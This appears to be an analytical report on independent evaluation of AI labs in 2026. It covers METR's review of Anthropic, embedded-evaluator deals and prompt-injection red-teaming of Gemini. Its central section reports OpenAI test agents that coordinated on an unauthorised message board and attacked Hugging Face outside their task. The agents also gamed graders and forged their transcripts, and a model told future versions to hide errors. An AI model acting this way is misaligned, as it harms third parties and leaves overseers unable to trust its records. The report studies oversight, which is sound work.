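The private version of the August report was less certain than the public one. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) recounts that Anthropic publicly said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement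 was consistent with the central estimate but omitted how close it was to two, which is important in an early-warning system.

### More access and more redaction

METR was more open about redactions in the second exercise than in the pilot. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say when Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

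METR had a lot to put in that table. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defended the decision, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would increase the dangers that worry METR.

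This reason is plausible, since a method for accelerating AI research could be dangerous in other hands. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and Anthropic decided what to remove. The cuts affect some of the most important claims. For example, METR said it saw no significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, but according to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. One sceptic quoted by Mother Jones wrote that the report "is missing too much".

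Even the full evidence might be inconclusive. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and Scripps News reports that METR's own team disagreed on some points. Giving a second evaluator the same access could show whether it would reach the same estimate, without Anthropic having to publish its methods.

The terms also varied between projects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a lighter METR review based solely on Anthropic's internal text. It appeared on 20 October, while the second exercise was still under way. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Readers therefore have to check the terms of each METR report, even when two reports cover the same company and appear within weeks of each other.

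METR now proposes that developers work with it to give the public evidence on three subjects: alignment, including whether training may hide signs of worse behaviour; control, meaning whether internal agents could get away with serious harm; and the acceleration of AI research. The autumn exercise dealt with the third subject at one company. It did not update the four-company assessment of rogue deployments, although METR had warned in May that such deployments could become substantially harder to stop within months.

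## An outside investigation after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done. Unlike auditors in a planned audit, who can repeat a test if the result is unclear, the researchers had to reconstruct a single event from the surviving records while OpenAI was still investigating it. Some of the agents had tried to falsify those records. The researchers also couldn't test the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had encrypted it and restricted access to it.

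### The attack and its disclosure

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. It had also turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability.

In its incident report, OpenAI dates the break-in to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After a security alert on 19 July, OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were involved. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

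On 29 July, OpenAI announced that METR and Redwood Research would assess the models' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face had published its own technical account by then (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and the researchers published separate reports on 26 August, of 37 and 91 pages according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

METR's outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the scale of the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had never authorised, and about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

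### Six days at OpenAI

The researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. As usual, METR took no payment but accepted free computing credits, and the team used about $400,000 worth.

They agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions: which models were involved, what instructions the models had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test contributed to their behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well the company had investigated. METR had just proposed a broader kind of inquiry that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, though according to The Decoder, METR thought a full version could take weeks or months.

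OpenAI planned one two-day visit, then invited the researchers back twice. The researchers' main evidence was a copy of the message board and a set of transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions.

| Visit | Records available | State of the inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then some 200 more; the full message board only late on the last day | Too uncertain about the data for confident conclusions |
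| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts; the full message board | Found that the transcripts covered only a minority of the activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts; the full message board | Covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board |

The researchers used the message board to check whether the transcripts were complete. On the second visit, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and at first the researchers could trace only three of these to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. On the third visit, the researchers traced 93 of another 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and linked six more to a probable author.

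The researchers had asked for broader data on 3 August. OpenAI chose to go ahead with the data already available because collecting the rest would take substantial time, and it supplied most of the rest two weeks later. The delay mattered because the researchers didn't learn until their third visit that some agents had successfully forged parts of their own transcripts. The forgeries appeared in about 7% of the transcripts, always as small trials that were easy to spot. A two-day inquiry would have missed them, and without the sampling check nobody outside OpenAI would have known how much data was missing.

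The researchers spoke to nine OpenAI staff in some depth, but had to request data rather than search OpenAI's systems themselves. Many transcripts had short gaps or ended early, and the agents had exchanged some messages outside them.

### Relying on AI agents to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so people could read only a small part of them. The researchers had AI agents do most of the reading, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR acknowledges that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers and that the team often had to defer to them anyway. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In a post quoted by Mother Jones, Greenblatt described the agents' output as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really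 hard to understand".

The choice of model made this worse. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. The researchers noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers saw no sign that Sol was lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. A second analysis with another developer's model would have been a useful check, although OpenAI might not have wanted a competitor's model to read its transcripts.

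This affects some findings more than others. The researchers could count messages fairly mechanically, but the figure of 700 attackers depends on how Sol classified each transcript. Findings that something was rare are weaker still, because Sol could have missed cases, just as an earlier search for deception missed the forged transcripts. For example, Sol found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. The team also didn't have time to read much of the output from several searches, including one on how agents evaded security checks.

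Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, said the result was "not exactly a complete study". That is true, but the researchers say that without AI they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available. Given more time, they could have checked a random sample of Sol's classifications by hand and published the error rate.

### OpenAI's report and the outside report

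OpenAI and the researchers agree on the main points. Agents stuck on tasks that were often impossible looked for ways to cheat, found one another and pooled their work. Many wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but carried on. The agents tried much harder to fool automated graders than to deceive people.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI supplied the researchers' data and drew on their work for its own report. The researchers did not see that report before publication or check its claims. One useful comparison comes from Hugging Face, which reported cutting off the intruders on 13 July, when the transcripts show the agents losing access.

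The two reports differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI mainly describes them as trying to find or steal solutions, while the researchers think most wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. In a sample of 100 agents, Sol classified about 60% as mainly trying to do this and about 30% as looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts, though METR warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI's shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), also describes agents that continued the attack because of mistaken beliefs about the grader, so the difference is partly one of emphasis. It still matters for prevention, because better protection for the answers would do little to stop an agent that already has the answer and wants to hide how it got it.

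OpenAI and METR also seem to disagree about the records. OpenAI says that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, while METR found forged passages in the transcripts it received. OpenAI may mean a different set of logs, but a reader can't tell. The researchers could have asked which logs OpenAI meant if they had read its draft.

The outside report adds the estimate of how many transcripts agents had forged, the search for agents that tried to warn a human, and a detailed account of the report's own weaknesses. But OpenAI is readers' only source on its own conduct. OpenAI says that an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June an alert led staff to the ExploitGym agents, and the on-call responders advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken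 administrator control of an internal server. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders handling the response did not know how significant the message board was.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these unflattering details, but the researchers had no mandate to ask whether the list was complete. They also did not check the reassuring claims that OpenAI's current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, and that the instructions and software used in its products can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this test. OpenAI says the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting the company's lawyers.

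Neither team could guarantee that the message board was intact, because by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July, agents had gained enough control to delete or edit messages. The researchers thought such tampering unlikely but couldn't rule it out. The cause of the behaviour is also unsettled. OpenAI found that cheating and serious unauthorised communication rose during training, and believes that agents trained to cooperate through an official tool began to do so through other channels. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI does not report training a model without the tool to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

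### OpenAI's influence on the outside report

The researchers could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI let them publish 30 verbatim, and they paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the internal model was trained and used. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

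OpenAI sent comments or redactions on four dates in August. In October, Reuters drew attention to the researchers' disclosure that they had changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their conclusions and praised the access they eventually got. But they also said they had worried about deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

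The researchers are unusually candid in saying this, and nothing suggests that they changed a finding to please OpenAI. But their assurance about redactions covers only missing information, so a reader can't tell whether an earlier draft gave a damaging fact more prominence or described it more harshly. When METR reviewed Anthropic's chapter on automated research, it published two versions, so readers could see what had changed. In this case the drafts also changed because new data arrived, so a list of the edits made in response to OpenAI's comments would be more useful than the drafts.

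One commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted a neutral body with the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, the American agency that investigates air crashes, and suggested that the law require this after sufficiently severe incidents. Investigators at such a body would worry less about being invited back. Editorial control soon became an issue again in the talks over embedded evaluators.

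### Why the timing of audits matters

Apollo Research argues that outsiders should assess training runs as well as finished models. Outside assessors could build expertise in scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own goals) and use it at several developers, but Apollo thinks this will work only if such assessments become normal practice.

The attack on Hugging Face supports the case for examining models earlier, although it wasn't clearly an example of scheming. OpenAI didn't intend to release the model that drove the attack, so a test tied to release might never have happened. Agents left their first known request for help on 12 May, during training, and in some cases OpenAI's training process rewarded them for breaking out of their assigned limits. A test of a finished model might reveal this tendency, and OpenAI has since built one that measures it, but testing at that stage is too late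 to prevent harm before release, a danger METR had warned about in 2025. The results of a test with all the product safeguards on might also look reassuring, if those safeguards reduce the behaviour as much as OpenAI says.

More frequent audits might not be enough. About two months passed between that first message and the break-in, so an auditor who came every three to six months could have missed the whole episode. METR's four-company assessment, published a week after the message, covered only February and March. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has suggested testing when a model beats the previous best during training. Brundage and colleagues propose extra reviews after serious incidents, which would also have suited this case.

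Early access also helps only if someone acts on the findings. OpenAI's staff had seen part of the problem in May and June, and an outside assessor with the same evidence but no way to reach senior leaders might have achieved no more. The best time for a short outside review was probably between the outage on 4 July and the restart on 7 July. The reviewer could have asked why isolated agents were leaving one another messages and whether the repairs would stop them. After the restart, agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July.

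## Evaluators inside the company: the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements

An evaluator already working inside OpenAI in early July could have asked about the agents' messages without waiting for an invitation. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in evaluators under an arrangement much like this. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that on 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking the AI industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He also proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge the same day. According to NPR, he promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

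Altman's phrase covers access but not the right to publish, and an evaluator needs both. An employee can look up records, read colleagues' messages and ask awkward questions, but can't publish the answers. An evaluator with the same rights couldn't tell the public anything, so the companies and the evaluators had to negotiate publication as well as access.

### What the evaluators wanted

Six days after the pledges, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted every leading AI company to accept at least these conditions:

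- Evaluators keep full editorial control. No AI company owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or makes their payment depend on what they find.
- Each company brings in several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- Evaluators publish their findings, methods, access and terms. The company may redact only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and it has a limited time to do so. Evaluators can also speak directly to the board.
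- The company doesn't retaliate against unflattering conclusions, for example by suing, and evaluators can be confident that their funding will continue.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. They can speak to staff one to one.

The right to speak to OpenAI's board would have been useful in July, when staff had noticed warning signs but the leaders handling the response didn't know how significant the message board was. The signatories included staff of evaluation organisations, who would benefit from generous terms. They also included Jacob Steinhardt, who heads the research lab Transluce, which agreed two months later to work at OpenAI on narrower terms.

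Apollo Research organises its work around specific claims, such as "training did not encourage the model to undermine its controls", and looks for evidence that would confirm or refute them. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo thinks a truly independent evaluation needs the same access as an employee, including all the relevant data, logs and documents, even if the developer would like to hide something unfavourable. John Steidley of Palisade Research says that if a model does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, only the training data can show whether the company trained it to do well on that test.

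A precise claim makes it easier to agree on what the evaluator must see, and it gives the evaluator something they could disprove. But a list of claims can leave out the most important problem. Before July, an assessor at OpenAI might not have thought to test whether isolated agents could organise themselves on a message board.

METR's proposals of 14 October would allow a broader search. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the alignment proposal sets out a method for understanding the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's agents. METR wants evaluators to have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including the training code and the company's simulation tools. Reuters reports that METR also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff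 and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access.

### What the companies were afraid of

In the same week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings could reveal trade secrets. One person familiar with the labs' past dealings said that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, a competitor could use the records of how a company rewarded its model during training to copy the method, but an evaluator needs those records to see whether the company rewarded deception.

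The companies also worried that evaluators working inside could take proprietary information to rivals, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The concern is reasonable because METR works with several competing developers, which makes it an attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

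However, a veto over the published report does little to prevent theft, because a dishonest evaluator or a hacker can steal secrets without publishing them there. Company laptops, supervised rooms and limits on copying files are better protection. Redaction deals with the separate danger that an honest evaluator publishes too much. Once a company has those protections, a veto over the conclusions mainly protects it from embarrassment.

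A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on. The agreement Anthropic announced on 15 October gave it much less control over publication than it had kept in METR's earlier reviews.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, says Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on alignment.

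Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. UA.News lists customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture among these categories. Reuters instead describes all three as off limits to METR. Both accounts may be right, since METR's staff could come across such information by accident, and Anthropic would then want it redacted.

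The exclusions go beyond what the AI Evaluator Forum's signatories would accept, because they allow access to be withheld only for the sensitive data of customers and other third parties. Excluding model architecture could affect safety findings. In its four-company assessment, METR relied partly on private architectural details when it judged that monitoring a model's written reasoning would probably reveal a harmful plan. If a new design let a model reason more without words, the embedded team would need to know. METR could still test the model for signs of this, or ask for the information under a separate agreement.

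Legal privilege could also keep important records from evaluators. After a serious incident, a company's lawyers may direct part of the investigation, and some of the resulting documents may be privileged. Nothing suggests that Anthropic would use privilege to keep evidence from METR, but an evaluator examining incidents should say when it could not see the lawyers' files.

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. At the lowest level, evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the middle level, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR's publication rights are similar to those at the middle level, but it has much wider access.

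SecureBio, at the lowest level, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. The subject justifies careful redaction, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic needs the power to stop a whole review. Anthropic's own safety policy gives reviewers under its formal process more freedom, allowing them to publish anything that isn't confidential. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face in October.

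Anthropic compared the METR arrangement to stationing examiners permanently in the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is in one respect, since a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff, while "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, calls the agreement the kind of oversight people have been asking for.

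METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks. That suggests six people could complete around ten such studies a year if they did nothing else. This is enough to answer several important questions in depth, but Krell is right that much of the company would go unexamined.

### OpenAI's summer pilot

OpenAI had tried embedded evaluation on a small scale before Altman's pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the researchers used OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has repaired all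 those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified the repairs.

OpenAI received the full 61-page report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose any redactions. Security is a good reason to withhold the details of a weakness in a monitoring system, but it is harder to see how an attacker could benefit from learning that a summary contains redactions. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

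### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI says each organisation gets access to the internal resources its evaluation needs, so the terms differ considerably.

#### Apollo Research

Apollo is sending six researchers to OpenAI for four months to examine "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine the controls on itself or on later versions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training that told its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

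Thezvi quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitoring could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and another on the remaining three. To assess the claims, it can examine relevant code and training data, see the models' outputs and rewards during training, and query intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI limits this access to agreed claims, models and periods. It may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable.

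OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), Apollo must also go through the company to follow up on confidential information.

Apollo can't publish information it learned from employees unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it in an attestation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule is partly reasonable, because employees can be wrong and a careful investigator would want a second source. But the second source is often the company being assessed, and an employee on a list chosen by management may be less candid.

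#### METR

METR plans two assessments. In the first, it will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR decides what to look for and how, within that run and the agreed access. It can sample checkpoints, the model's recorded attempts at tasks, and alerts from OpenAI's monitoring.

Of the four agreements, this one seems the best designed for finding a problem nobody expected. It also covers the stage at which OpenAI says cheating and unauthorised communication had increased before the attack on Hugging Face. But the assessment covers only one run, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote quoted by Mother Jones that it is "less expansive" than METR's October proposal.

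The second assessment would test whether OpenAI's monitoring can detect dangerous behaviour. OpenAI and METR had agreed to it only in outline, and Infobae reports that its scope was still under discussion.

#### Transluce and Goodfire

Transluce will assess whether the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training are good enough. It also plans a 2027 study of how OpenAI uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release. That study is closer to an audit of the company, because a good test has little effect if managers can ignore a bad result. Mother Jones reports that Transluce can use only models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

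Goodfire will send researchers to examine models' internal signals during training, find unwanted behaviour and help correct it. OpenAI promises "deep access" without defining it. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Thezvi says this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public little independent information about them.

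### The terms compared

In this table, "unclear" means that press accounts of the agreement leave the point open.

| Evaluator | Scope | Access | Conversations with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices; six people | Close to that of in-house risk teams, with three excluded categories | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
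| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of the August risk report | Limited | Unclear | Needs approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion; six people for four months | Agreed claims, models and periods | Employees chosen by OpenAI | Own conclusions; OpenAI can redact evidence and Apollo can explain the effect |
| METR at OpenAI | One large training run; monitoring, if the parties agree | Samples of checkpoints, training records and monitoring records | Unclear | Unclear |
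| Transluce at OpenAI | Tests after training; release decisions in 2027 | Models and documents approved by OpenAI | Researchers approved by OpenAI | Unclear |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | "Deep access", undefined | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Mainly for OpenAI; some findings public |

OpenAI does better than Anthropic on one of the Forum's conditions because it has brought in four organisations with different methods, while Anthropic has given wide access to only one. A failure that METR misses in the training records might appear in Goodfire's analysis of the model's internals. METR's agreement with Anthropic is clearly stronger than Apollo's with OpenAI on access to staff and the right to contest redactions.

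### What the public would read about an unfavourable finding

Suppose a company claims that training gave its model no reason to hide mistakes. An evaluator finds training records showing that the model earned a higher reward whenever it deleted an error message. The records also reveal how the company calculates rewards, which is a trade secret. In an interview, an engineer says that her team noticed the problem months ago and a manager decided to continue. The evaluator concludes that the company's claim is false and that its managers knew.

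Under METR's agreement with Anthropic, the public would read both conclusions. Anthropic could remove the reward calculation only if it fell into one of the permitted categories, and if METR thought the cut was unjustified, it could tell readers so. The engineer could speak to METR as she would to a colleague. Press accounts of the agreement mention no attestation rule.

An evaluator at Anthropic's lowest level would need the company's approval before publishing anything. If Anthropic refused, the public might never learn that the evaluator had reached a conclusion. Readers know that SecureBio's review is under way, so a long silence would look suspicious, but they couldn't tell whether the review had been suppressed or was just taking a long time.

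Apollo could publish its conclusion about the model. OpenAI could have the reward calculation redacted as confidential, and Apollo could explain how much its conclusion depended on it. The engineer's statement would be harder to use. Apollo could hear it only if she was on the approved list or OpenAI had agreed to the conversation, and would then have to ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI confirmed it, readers would learn that a manager had known. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could look for a document that proved it, but Apollo's access covers claims about the model, which might not include a manager's decision. The public could then read that training had rewarded concealment and that OpenAI had declined to attest to an employee's statement, but not what the statement was.

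Goodfire would report the finding first to OpenAI's researchers. They might correct the reward within days, which would do more for safety than a report published months later. The public might eventually read about Goodfire's method for finding the problem. Under the summer pilot's terms, readers would have got a broad summary and might not have known that anything was missing. What the public would read from METR or Transluce about their work at OpenAI depends on publication terms that the press has not reported.

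METR's November report on Anthropic reached an unfavourable conclusion based on confidential evidence, though it came from an exercise separate from the embedded programme. METR compared the public and private versions of the August risk report and concluded, as KSL reports, that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic allowed that sentence to appear but redacted more detailed estimates. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

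In that exercise, Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't public. The agreement for the embedded team limits redactions to certain categories. If UA.News has listed them all, Anthropic couldn't redact a method for speeding up research unless the method concerned the model's architecture. Anthropic removed this kind of evidence in November. If the embedded team makes a similar finding, Anthropic will have to publish details it considers dangerous or find a category that covers them.

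### Whether OpenAI kept its pledge

Many AI safety researchers think the November agreements fall far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She asked people to imagine being an "employee" who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. She said interviews matter because "they help you find your blind spots".

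The history of the Hugging Face attack supports her view. An evaluator who could read staff discussions in late May might have learned by chance that an agent was using a message board. An evaluator working under Apollo's terms would first have needed a reason to ask about it, and then OpenAI's permission to speak to the right team.

OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. She said it had chosen those most important for assessing timely safety claims. This is a fair defence of the agreements as a pilot. An assessor testing a specific claim doesn't need to read every message in the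 company, and narrow access reduces the damage from a leak. Apollo called the arrangement an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

It is a weaker defence of the claim that OpenAI has kept its promise. Thezvi points out that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary deal between AI companies and the US government, and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He is glad the assessments are happening and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but says they don't amount to employee-level access. Apollo's terms alone make that hard to dispute. OpenAI could still meet the pledge later if it treats the pilot as a start.

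### Who counts as independent

Both companies chose their own evaluators, and experts told Reuters that this was a concern. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves individual team members. A company has good reason to screen visitors for security risks, but the power to approve team members would also let it exclude a persistent critic.

Goodfire has the closest commercial ties. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, relaying a report by The Information, says OpenAI approached Goodfire several times in the summer while investigating its safety incidents. A senior OpenAI manager suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or forming some other commercial partnership. Goodfire's most recent funding round, in February, had valued it at $1.25 billion. The two companies didn't reach a deal, because Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth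 more in the long term if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers.

Thezvi invites readers to draw their own conclusions about Goodfire's motives. Goodfire preserved its formal independence by refusing the offer, but it still wants AI developers as customers, and OpenAI is one of the largest developers. Anthropic has a small stake in Goodfire, having invested $1 million in 2025. The Forum's signatories would exclude an embedded evaluator that had other significant business with the developer. Such ties would matter much more if OpenAI cited Goodfire's work as independent proof that a model was safe than they do while Goodfire mainly helps OpenAI's researchers find faults.

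None of the embedded teams seems to have published a report by late November 2026. METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report doesn't count, because the review's terms still included a veto. Apollo gave no starting date when it announced its pilot at OpenAI.

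## Red-teaming that developers run after release: automated attackers and bug bounties

The outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI spend weeks or months on a few agreed questions. Red-teaming after release has to be more continuous, so developers use AI models that can produce far more attacks than a human team could, and they pay outsiders who find flaws.

### How the loop works

An AI agent that reads a user's email can come across instructions that somebody else put there, such as an order to forward private documents. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker plants the instructions in material the agent will read and never talks to it directly. To protect such an agent, a developer can repeat these steps:

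1. **Choose a threat and define failure.** In this case, the agent fails if it sends private data to the attacker. With an exact definition, a program can count failures without a person reading every conversation.
2. **Generate attacks.** Staff, paid outsiders and AI models write malicious emails and change their approach when one doesn't work.
3. **Rank the findings.** An attack that works on most users is more urgent than one that worked once in an unusual conversation.
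4. **Repair.** The developer can retrain the model to ignore such instructions, filter incoming email, or restrict the agent, for example by making it ask the user before it sends anything.
5. **Retest.** The developer runs the old attacks again and searches for new ones that beat the repair. It also checks that the agent still does its ordinary work, since an agent that refuses everything is safe but useless.
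6. **Watch live use.** Any new kind of attack goes into the tests, and the loop starts again.

A new model restarts the loop, even if it is better than the old one. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that Google DeepMind has run on successive versions of Gemini since early 2024. Versions that were better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack, presumably because they were also better at following the attacker's instructions. A new tool or a newly reported attack also restarts the loop. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that OpenAI can copy techniques it sees real attackers using and test its defences against them.

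### Google's attacks on Gemini

Shi and colleagues gave Gemini invented conversations containing a passport number, a social security number or a password-reset code. The user then asked for a summary of an email or calendar invitation in which an automated attacker had planted instructions. The attack succeeded only if Gemini used its email or calendar tool to pass on the private item. The attacker didn't know the item in advance, so a good attack had to work across many conversations. The team developed each attack on one set of conversations and tested it on another.

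When Gemini 2.0 had no special defences, at least one of three automated attack methods succeeded in more than 70% of the test conversations in every scenario. Developing a highly successful attack cost less than $10. The team tested the model without the extra protections in Google's products, so real users faced a lower risk than the tests measured.

The team then tested eight defences, first with attacks developed against the undefended model and then with attacks that the automated attackers adapted to each defence. In 16 of the 24 combinations of defence and attack method, the adapted attacks did at least as well as the original ones. Where they did worse, the team suspected that the defence had given the attackers confusing feedback without making the model any safer.

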